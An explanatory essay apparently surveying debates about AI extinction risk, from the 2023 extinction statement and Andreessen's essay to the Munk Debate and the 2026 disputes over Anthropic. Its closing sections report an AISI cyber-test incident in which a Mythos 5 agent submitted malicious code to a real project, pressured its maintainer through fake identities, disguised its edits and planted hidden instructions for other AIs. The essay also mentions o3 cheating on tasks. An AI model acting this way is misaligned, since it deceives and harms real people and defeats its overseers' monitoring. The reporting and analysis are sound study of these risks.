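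They also questioned the first premise. Several groups of researchers could each do careful, harmless work that becomes dangerous when someone combines it. A defender could reply that combining it without thinking was itself a human failing, but if every possible disaster counts as human failing, the premise becomes trivial and useless for deciding what to fix. Finally, they objected that people may be too frail to do what is necessary, particularly if a mistake with superintelligence cannot be undone.

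One of the co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the team was not entirely neutral. The reasoning is still sound within its limits, but it is weaker against Lazar and his co-authors, who never claimed that research on extreme risks was unnecessary. They wrote that such risks should be part of the conversation without dominating it. That is a claim about how to divide money and attention among dangers, which no formal argument can settle.

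The evidence from 2026 counts against the order of events that Lazar and his colleagues expected. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described that year's incidents as ones in which agents worked towards goals nobody had specified. This required neither a malicious person to act first nor the unpredictable scientific advance that Lazar and his colleagues thought most signatories were expecting. People were still responsible in that they had built the agents in a hurry and given them the opportunity.

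### The signatories fall out

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety treated the signatures of chief executives as a reason to take the danger seriously. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it turned against one of those executives, Amodei of Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* said his company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build an AI that can improve itself. The statement's signatories considered this a reckless attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good and called on people to reject it.

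Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, set out the Center's charges that Anthropic had warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). By then the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

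The law professor Laurence Tribe, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, had signed in 2023 and signed again. Krueger, who had come up with the idea of the single sentence, also signed both times. Hinton and Bengio were not on the list when the Center published it. New allies included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile Torres, who had attacked the 2023 statement. People who disagreed about extinction could agree that Anthropic was gaining too much power, a concern close to what Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had feared in 2023.

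As before, the signatories' credentials need scrutiny. A Fields Medal does not qualify a mathematician to inspect a company's safety practices, and several signatories run AI companies themselves. The organisers admitted that the charge of racing also applies to Anthropic's competitors. They singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. In its defence, Anthropic could point to Amodei's call to slow the industry down and to its delay in training its next model, which he disclosed twelve days later.

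Amodei had not clearly withdrawn his 2023 warning. Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, described a television interview that September in which Amodei avoided saying directly whether AI could kill everyone, and called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Soares took this as evasion. But someone who puts the risk at 5% could consistently describe it that way and still want it to be a global priority. It is harder to say whether such a person should be building the technology.

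Bengio had answered it in October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he asked researchers he had trained, and others who had built on his work, to consider leaving those companies. He said that the companies' safety teams were not doing enough to slow the race, partly because their work could conflict with releasing the next model. He wrote that Altman and Amodei had given speeches very similar to his at the Security Council, but did not act like people who believed they had a choice. He rejected the argument that a company must race because its rivals would be worse.

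Some researchers had already quit. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left in September because he thought the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Bengio quoted him describing colleagues who felt resigned to the race, kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

Bengio's appeal has a weakness, which he partly conceded. Safety researchers inside a company can see its models and influence its decisions, and less cautious people may replace them if they leave. He also had an interest in the outcome, because he wanted the researchers to join LawZero, the non-profit he had founded in Montreal to build AI without dangerous goals. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

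People who leave AI companies can still have some influence over them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said he was moving to METR, the non-profit that had caught o3 cheating. METR had recently investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, in which, he wrote, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident that severe partly through luck.

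## Andreessen's essay and the charge that warnings served the companies

On 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published a long attack on its signatories and everyone else who feared AI. Andreessen had co-founded Netscape, the browser company, and now ran the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called AI quite possibly the best thing civilisation had ever created and its development a moral obligation. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023), he told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

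### A machine without wants

Andreessen called the fear that AI would decide to kill people a "category error", the mistake of thinking something has a property that things of its kind cannot have, such as asking what the number seven weighs. Evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, he wrote, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He argued that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

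Andreessen was right that AI has no evolutionary history of fighting for survival, which removes one reason to expect a hostile machine. But the argument for risk never depended on AI being alive or having feelings. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm that invests in AI, cited the familiar example of a powerful system whose goal is to make paperclips.

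The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed Andreessen's claim that AI is "controlled by people". The futurist Gerd Leonhard, who collected several replies to the essay, quotes him in *Marc Andreessen’s “Why AI Will Save the World”* (2023) as saying that the claim of complete control "is obviously false, and a hacker like Marc should know that". Patel pointed out that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want a meltdown. Andreessen could answer that the reactor had no intent to cause harm. That would support his point about motives but not his claim about control, and a loss of control can kill people even without such intent.

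Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, noticed that Andreessen changed his description of AI to suit his argument. Andreessen wrote that AI tutors would be "infinitely compassionate", but a few pages later he described AI as only code that wanted nothing. Jacobs made this criticism even though he, like Andreessen, saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

Andreessen also asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI had and what would falsify it. The demand was reasonable, but his own argument does not meet it, because if it is a category error to say that a machine has goals, no experiment could show that one does. In August 2025 he still held that AI is best understood as code (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025, *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*). OpenAI's models were also code when they broke into Hugging Face the following summer, so the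 description can be accurate but of little use in predicting what a system will do.

### The price of delay

The second argument is that human intelligence improves almost everything people care about, including health, income and the ability to resolve conflicts, and that AI would add to that intelligence. Andreessen imagined a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, and advisers who would reduce deaths in war by helping generals make fewer terrible decisions. If he was right, every year of delay harms people, though no one can identify them.

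Point Nine agreed with all of these hopes. Others asked whom the better decisions would benefit. A reply in WIRED, which Leonhard quotes, argued that an endlessly helpful assistant could help its user commit genocide as readily as improve a factory. Jacobs thought Andreessen had misunderstood war, since armies often kill people because they want to, not because they lack information.

Andreessen denied that AI would cause mass unemployment. He blamed this fear on the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When machines make goods cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire people to make those. Workers with better tools also produce more, so employers compete to pay them more. This argument describes most past inventions well, but he extended it to AI that could do *all* human work, where it is much weaker. If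 a machine can do any job for a dollar an hour, new demand may create plenty of work without giving any employer a reason to pay a person more than that. Andreessen expected prices to fall almost to zero too, but people without wages would still need some income, perhaps from owning shares or from the state.

Andreessen also expected AI's owners to sell it to everybody, because the whole world is the biggest market. Leonhard replied that American productivity had grown for decades without a matching rise in the average worker's pay. Andreessen's argument supports the claim that people will get cheap access to AI, but not that they will get a fair share of the profits.

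Large benefits do not settle whether to delay advanced AI. Suppose that it would save a million lives a year. A six-month delay would then lead to 500,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 500,000 ÷ 8 billion, or one in 16,000. A ten-year delay would lead to ten million more deaths and would have to reduce the chance by more than one in 800. These invented figures leave out wealth, which favours speed, and future generations, which favour caution. They show that Andreessen's case for speed works only if the risk is close to zero or delay would not reduce it. His case therefore depends heavily on the category error argument.

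Andreessen accepted one danger, that AI would help bad people do bad things. He thought existing laws already covered every such use anyone had proposed, and he wanted governments and companies to use AI for defence. Some evidence from computer security supports him. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's model Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them. But a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, and nobody can protect people that quickly in an epidemic. Laws that threaten prison also do little to deter an attacker who is willing to die.

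### "We win, they lose"

Andreessen thought the greatest risk was that China would lead the world in AI. He wrote that its government saw AI as a tool for controlling its population and meant to spread that system abroad. His answer was Ronald Reagan's summary of how to end the Cold War: "We win, they lose." He found the argument effective, telling an interviewer that his conversations with policymakers "go very differently" once China comes up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*).

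Patel thought much of the harm from a Chinese lead would come from neglect of alignment. A reader objected that a government so determined to have obedient AI had every reason to work on alignment. Either way, winning the race helps only if the winner can control what it has built. A lead by democracies would address the fear of a surveillance state, but it would not make a misaligned superintelligence any safer.

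Jacobs asked why the United States could not oppose China's plans without also enriching investors. Andreessen's proposals also conflict with each other. He wanted to defeat the Chinese government, but he also wanted no barriers to open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, including that government.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's last argument was about the people giving the warnings, whom he divided into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that society needs new rules, and "bootleggers", who expect to make money from them. The economist Bruce Yandle had introduced these terms in 1983, using the example of laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

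Yandle wanted to explain why so many regulations with a moral purpose also suit particular businesses. Suppose an AI licence costs $10 million a year. A company with a billion dollars in revenue pays 1% of it, but a start-up with $5 million in revenue has to close. If start-ups would otherwise have taken $30 million of the large company's profits, the licence leaves that company $20 million better off. Its customers pay higher prices, but each loses so little that hardly any will write to a politician. The company has a strong reason to lobby, and the Baptists give the politician a respectable reason to agree. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules to serve its established firms.

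Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis partly to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and pointed out that those banks had since grown much larger. Their growth is consistent with capture, but the law may still have made them safer. It also subjected them to regular tests of whether they could survive another crisis.

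Andreessen expected the heads of AI companies to seek a similar government-protected cartel. He also counted as a probable bootlegger anyone who drew a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic". When Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links, he found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI as well as some dangers. By Andreessen's standard, paying people to work on any danger would be a reason to doubt that the danger exists. He compared the rest of the movement to an apocalyptic cult, and suggested that some scientists confessed guilt about AI to claim credit for its importance.

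Andreessen had much more money at stake than a university researcher. He ended the essay saying that his firm was "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as it could. The firm now manages over $90 billion, according to the podcast host Harry Stebbings in Versolexis' *Marc Andreessen will a16z go public*. The newsletter Disconnect noted that the firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before that boom collapsed, and that optimism about AI would raise the value of AI companies whether or not they kept their promises. Andreessen's plan suited his business because it would protect start-ups, which venture capitalists own, from both regulation and a cartel of larger rivals.

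However, money alone does not explain Andreessen's view, because other investors with similar interests, including Point Nine, disagreed with him about the danger. In *Why AI may not save the world*, a private equity investor who was "MASSIVELY bullish" on AI called Andreessen's understanding of the risks quite basic.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *The Dial of Progress*, offered a kinder explanation for why Andreessen, an intelligent man, had made arguments that Mowshowitz considered bizarrely poor. He suspected that Andreessen believed public debate could not handle nuance and had only a single dial, which turned all progress up or down, from housing and energy to AI. On that view, a narrow rule to prevent extinction would become a broad rule against useful technology, so it was better to cheer for progress than to worry about the accuracy of each argument. Mowshowitz partly agreed about the dial.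 But he noted that during the COVID-19 pandemic some people had insisted on details, such as the difference between meeting indoors and outdoors, and had gradually improved the rules. He proposed a trade in which people worried about extinction would campaign for progress elsewhere, and the optimists would help with narrow safety measures, privately if necessary.

### Was the fear an advertisement?

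Many of the industry's fiercest critics shared Andreessen's suspicion of the executives, though they had little else in common with him. The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant wrote that for someone in Sam Altman's position, apocalyptic talk "serves your marketing strategy". A company that says its product might end the world is also saying the product is extremely powerful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* used the slogan "The paranoia is the marketing", and an opinion piece in Undark suggested that scientists might exaggerate the danger to make their own work seem important.

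The column HeraldNet reprinted as *We should worry more about AI's creators than AI itself* reported that more than a decade earlier, DeepMind's founders had spoken openly about the existential threat when they asked investors such as Peter Thiel for money, and they got it. The fear did not put investors off, and the founders were expressing it long before they had a chatbot to sell. Altman similarly wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

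Marketing is a poor explanation for the statement as a whole. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, and many were academics with no product to promote. Marketing is a more plausible explanation for the executives, but it is hard to test because they could have signed the same sentence out of sincere concern or to promote their products.

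The other accusation was that companies wanted to write their own rules. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz compared their warnings to the tactics of Facebook, which had asked for regulation and was then included in discussions about it. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the journalist Natasha Lomas, who pointed out that the statement lobbied politicians to focus on reducing risk and did not call for a pause. This accusation is easier to check than the one about marketing, because companies have since had to take positions on actual laws.

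### What the companies lobbied for

Altman testified before a US Senate committee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. This is close to what the bootlegger theory predicts, since OpenAI was in a better position than almost anyone to obtain a licence. But Altman said the rules should not burden smaller companies and open-source projects below a high threshold of capability. Such a licence would have applied to OpenAI first and protected it mainly from rivals that later grew large enough to need one.

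In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for less regulation. TIME reported in June 2023, citing documents it had obtained, that the company had lobbied officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default under the EU's AI Act. Some of the changes OpenAI wanted appeared in the later text. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat within days. His position was not necessarily hypocritical, because the European rules were mostly about uses such as hiring and policing, and someone could think them too strict while wanting tough controls on far more powerful systems.

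That explanation did not apply to California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, because the bill was aimed at catastrophes. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. This was consistent with Altman's testimony, but it was also convenient, because Congress had not passed any. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several. Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September.

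The opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence against the idea that the leading companies would welcome any strict regulation. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because a bootlegger wants a law that hurts competitors more than himself, and SB 1047 exempted small competitors and put the costs on the largest companies. Their opposition fits a simpler form of self-interest, in which a company praises regulation in general but resists any law that would bind it.

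In May 2025, the Washington Post reported, Altman told the Senate that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI. Two years earlier he had asked for a licensing agency. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political fund, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million and opposed a patchwork of state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Andreessen had seemed to have OpenAI in mind when he warned about bootleggers, but he and Brockman were now paying for the same campaign. Brockman nevertheless signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence in November 2026.

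In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had already accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Of the leading developers, Anthropic fits the bootlegger theory best, because it both warns of disaster and pays to promote regulation. But the Center for AI Safety accused it of lobbying to weaken safety bills, which a company that wanted the most burdensome rules possible would be unlikely to do.

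Andreessen himself has hardly moved. In Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), in *Beyond P(doom)*, he still names regulation among the main barriers to progress.

### When a motive is evidence

This lobbying is not evidence for or against the claim that AI could cause extinction, just as bootleggers' profits from Prohibition did not make alcohol harmless. Andreessen acknowledged that it was not enough to "impugn their motives" and wrote that the arguments deserved consideration on their merits, but he then devoted much of his reply on extinction to a comparison with cults.

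A motive matters when people have to take a speaker's word for something. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. A scientist with nothing to gain would warn you 80% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it were not. After hearing her warning, you should raise your estimate to

0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

Now suppose an executive would give the same warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real, because it is good for business. The 0.2 in the formula becomes 0.8, and your estimate stays at 10%. His warning is no reason to raise or lower your estimate, though people often take the marketing charge as a reason to lower it.

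A speaker's motive matters much less when other people can check the claim. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos's hacking skills were good publicity, but Mozilla had 271 real flaws to repair. A warning also deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it, because people are less likely to do that for profit. Hinton gave up a job at Google, while Altman gave up very little by signing the extinction statement. Andreessen would probably have called AI safe whether it was or not, so his assurance should leave the estimate at 10% too.

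## The Munk Debate: is human-level AI far off, and would it want power?

Two weeks after Andreessen wrote that machines want nothing, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued the same view more carefully in Toronto. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, filled Roy Thomson Hall on 22 June 2023 for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bengio spoke for the motion with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped lead the campaign for the pause letter. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Mitchell, who studies AI and human thinking at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, spoke against it.

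Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Afterwards, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it, which Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. But the voting system failed at the end. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, noted that a show of hands produced no clear majority, so the organisers had to collect the final votes by email. It is not known how many people replied.

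Support could have appeared to fall from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind if 57% of the motion's supporters and 65% of its opponents answered the later email. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that is the net change. The result would have been the same if 10% had switched to opposing the motion and 7% to supporting it. The motion was also vague about how likely a danger must be to count as a threat, so two people who both put the risk at 2% could have voted differently. The supporters argued that even a small chance was enough, while LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

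### Two opponents who disagreed with each other

LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons:

| | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| **Will machines become more intelligent than people?** | Yes, but not through language models | Not in the foreseeable future |
| **Why would such a machine be safe?** | Engineers would design it to obey | It would understand what people wanted |

LeCun's and Mitchell's reasons for expecting safety do not fit together well, because engineers need LeCun's design for obedience only if intelligence alone does not guarantee good behaviour. Von Wendt, who supported the motion and admitted his bias, suspected that the difference helped their side anyway, because LeCun sounded moderate next to Mitchell.

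Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also supported the motion, thought the two sides had often talked past each other. LeCun argued that there was no threat because engineers would deal with any dangers, while Bengio wanted people to admit that there was a threat so that they would deal with it. Byrnes compared this to fires in a city. An outsider can say that fires rarely spread, but the fire chief has to treat them as a serious danger, because they stay contained only if the fire service does its job. LeCun and Bengio could have agreed about how likely engineers were to succeed and still taken opposite sides.

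Byrnes also complained that all four speakers kept changing the subject from whether the danger existed to how soon it might arrive and what governments should do about it. He said Mitchell also changed it to which problems deserved attention first. Some of the confusion continued after the debate, when von Wendt reported that Bengio had put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 50%. Bengio wrote to correct him. The figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

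### Was human-level AI far off?

Mitchell argued that language models lack most of what people know about the world. In an interview with The Hub before the debate, she said that people have bodies and experiment with their surroundings from infancy, learning how objects and other people behave. She said much of this knowledge is never written down, and she did not think a language model could have the same kind of knowledge because it only receives text. On stage, she added that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had also expected superhuman machines and had been wrong.

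That history shows that experts can be too optimistic, but Tegmark gave a more recent example of them being too pessimistic. He told The Hub that three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought machines would take decades to master language.

LeCun's objection was narrower. He expected human-level AI to arrive eventually, but thought language models lacked essential components. A model such as GPT-4 is autoregressive, which means it writes one small piece of text at a time and predicts each piece from everything before it. LeCun said such systems could not plan, and bet that within five years systems that could reason and were easier to control would replace them.

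Bengio agreed that something was missing. He said current models blurt out answers, usually good but sometimes completely wrong, because they do not think before they speak. But many researchers were working on the problem, and he could not tell whether they would need a few years or decades. He wanted to start preparing either way, because governments had been so slow to act on climate change. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the debate and sided with the opponents, wrote in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that Bengio and Mitchell agreed more than they realised.

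As Byrnes pointed out, the objection that human-level AI is far off also had a logical weakness, because the motion set no deadline. If astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2123, hardly anyone would deny that it was an existential threat. A distant danger is still real, though its distance is a good reason to worry less about next year and possibly a reason to wait for better information.

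Evidence since 2023 counts heavily against the claim that language models cannot reason or plan. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must experiment to discover the rules and the goal. This resembles the kind of learning Mitchell thought language models lacked. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game when the test came out, while the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, in ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

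Progress in mathematics was just as fast. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. Fourteen months earlier, the best model had scored about 5%.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence, because nobody knew the answer in advance. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) described how Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a machine that could only produce plausible text would not pass.

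LeCun can fairly reply that the models have changed. They now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which resembles the deliberate thinking that Bengio said was missing. But they still produce text one piece at a time. The five years in LeCun's prediction do not end until June 2028, so it has not yet failed, although the systems he expected to vanish now lead the field. He had not changed his mind by the end of 2025, when he left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

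Mitchell never gave a date, so no result can strictly refute her. She has continued to distinguish correct answers from understanding. In 2025 she and her colleagues tested reasoning models on visual puzzles and found that some matched people's accuracy but often explained their answers with rules based on superficial features. This is a good reason to doubt that the models think as people do, but a much weaker reason to think they are safe, because a model can find a security hole without reasoning as a person would. Games and proofs have clear right answers, so AI's results on them do not show that it can match people in work where success is harder to define.

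### Would a machine want power?

LeCun thought people confused intelligence with a desire to dominate. He told The Hub that humans, baboons and chimpanzees care about rank because they evolved to live in hierarchies, whereas orangutans do not want to dominate anybody. He added that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to be leaders. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quoted him calling the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines".

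LeCun proposed "objective-driven AI". According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, people would give such a system objectives and safety constraints to control its behaviour, and engineers would build in emotions such as empathy. He admitted to The Hub that nobody had built one, so he did not know if it would work. He compared the demand for proof of safety to asking engineers in 1930 to make turbojets safe before anyone had invented them. Tegmark replied on stage that gradual improvement works for weaker technologies, but that the damage from a single failure grows with a technology's power.

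In the same interview, LeCun called the chatbots of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe". His promise of docile machines therefore applied to a design that did not exist, while companies were spending billions on those chatbots. He was not very worried, because he didn't believe that larger language models would reach human-level intelligence.

Bengio's argument relied on instrumental convergence and did not require an AI to care about rank. He told The Hub that an AI might need to survive, control its surroundings, and please or fool people just to finish its assigned job. LeCun's example of orangutans does not answer this well, since an orangutan with no interest in status still wants to eat and stay alive.

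Byrnes thought this was probably the main reason he and LeCun disagreed. LeCun believed he knew in outline how to build an obedient AI, while Byrnes expected the same design to produce one that pursued its own interests and did not care about humanity. LeCun's answer to the threat of criminals and terrorists using AI also depends on this question, because good people cannot rely on a powerful AI if nobody knows how to make it obey. He argued that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they would have more powerful AI, and pointed out that social networks already used AI to remove terrorist propaganda.

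Mitchell went further than LeCun and said that existing systems had no desires or agency. She had looked into the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to him about being a robot. She said a person had suggested TaskRabbit and typed everything in, because the model could not use the web. She thought people found it hard not to see goals in a machine that talks.

Tegmark described a danger that does not depend on what machines want. Companies that replace their workers and managers with AI might outcompete those that don't, and armies with AI generals might defeat armies without them. Everyone would then have a reason to hand over more decisions to AI, until people were neither in control nor economically useful. Mitchell answered that AI would not become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life. This repeats the objection that human-level AI is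 far off, which has become weaker as models have improved. She also doubted on stage that AI always makes a company perform better. That point holds up better, because competition gives no one a reason to replace people who still do the work better than AI.

Gans thought both sides had missed the best objections, and offered three that would apply even if a superintelligence appeared. The first was that killing everyone would have significant drawbacks for the machine. If it was patient, it could find far more resources in space, and it might want to keep its options open on Earth. The second was that the machine would face its own control problem. If it built a smarter successor, it could not be sure the successor would share its goals, so it might improve itself slowly or not at all. Finally, he asked why we have seen no hostile superintelligences from other planets, although alien civilisations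 would have had billions of years to build them.

His second argument is the most useful, because it gives a reason to expect a slower intelligence explosion without assuming that the AI is friendly. The first argument counts against a deliberate war but not against extinction as a side effect. Tegmark gave the example of people who cut down rainforest for money and wiped out species they had nothing against. The lack of any sign of alien superintelligence is hard to interpret. Gans himself noted that we have not seen friendly superintelligences either, and perhaps few civilisations are near enough for us to notice.

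### Would it know what people meant?

Mitchell's third objection was to stories like Bengio's, in which a machine told to fix climate change gets rid of the people causing it. On stage she called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, arguing that a machine smarter than people in every respect would have enough common sense to know that nobody wanted that. She had argued similarly in an earlier debate with Stuart Russell, where, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant by incomplete instructions.

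This is a good reply to stories in which the machine makes a stupid mistake. But Mitchell's argument depends partly on her definition of intelligence. A system that could plan, hack and persuade better than any person but misread its orders would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

Understanding a wish is also different from acting on it. Byrnes divided common sense into knowledge of facts, such as that elephants are bigger than mice, and knowledge of what is right, such as that it is bad to murder a friend for his belongings. Some sociopaths know what is right but are not moved by it. Tegmark made the point on stage by saying that Hitler would have done more harm if he had been more intelligent. Mitchell had still not accepted this in her 2024 interview.

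### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026 a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, unexpectedly produced evidence on both of these objections. AISI was testing how well seven models could hack two simulated computer networks to find a protected piece of data. It had given the models internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

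AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

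Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. One posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it judged that some attempts came close to succeeding.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs:

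| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The clean record of the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks. If they misbehaved in 5% of runs, there would still be about a 10% chance that all 44 runs would be clean.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. This is very close to what Bengio described in 2023, and the agent showed no sign of interest in rank or domination. LeCun was right that a machine need not have such a drive, but its absence did not protect the maintainer. Mitchell's correction of the TaskRabbit story does not apply here, because no person suggested the fake identities or typed in the messages. However, the agents did not seek power in general. They sought only a way to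 solve the problem in front of them, and none tried to break out of its isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems.

The test conditions made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. AISI also had not forbidden it to contact people or use the open internet in this way. But the agent sometimes behaved like this even when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

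It was also unclear whether the model knew that its targets were real. If it thought everyone involved was simulated, its behaviour would be no more sinister than bluffing in a game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

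This is the most direct evidence against Mitchell's third objection, because the model could describe what was wrong with the attack and carried it out anyway. In a milder case, OpenAI's o3 had cheated on its tasks and then wrote that this was not what the user wanted. Neither model is a superintelligence, so Mitchell could still be right about a much more capable one. But her view that understanding would bring good behaviour does not hold for the systems that exist. The false justifications also make monitoring harder, because someone who reads a model's reasoning may see it write that the targets are simulated and dismiss a real attack as harmless.

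Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's findings, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", even though Anthropic had an obvious interest in how people judged its model. Such incidents seem to be rare. In September Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had covered four other cases, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, so the models had fewer chances to do harm than the total suggests.

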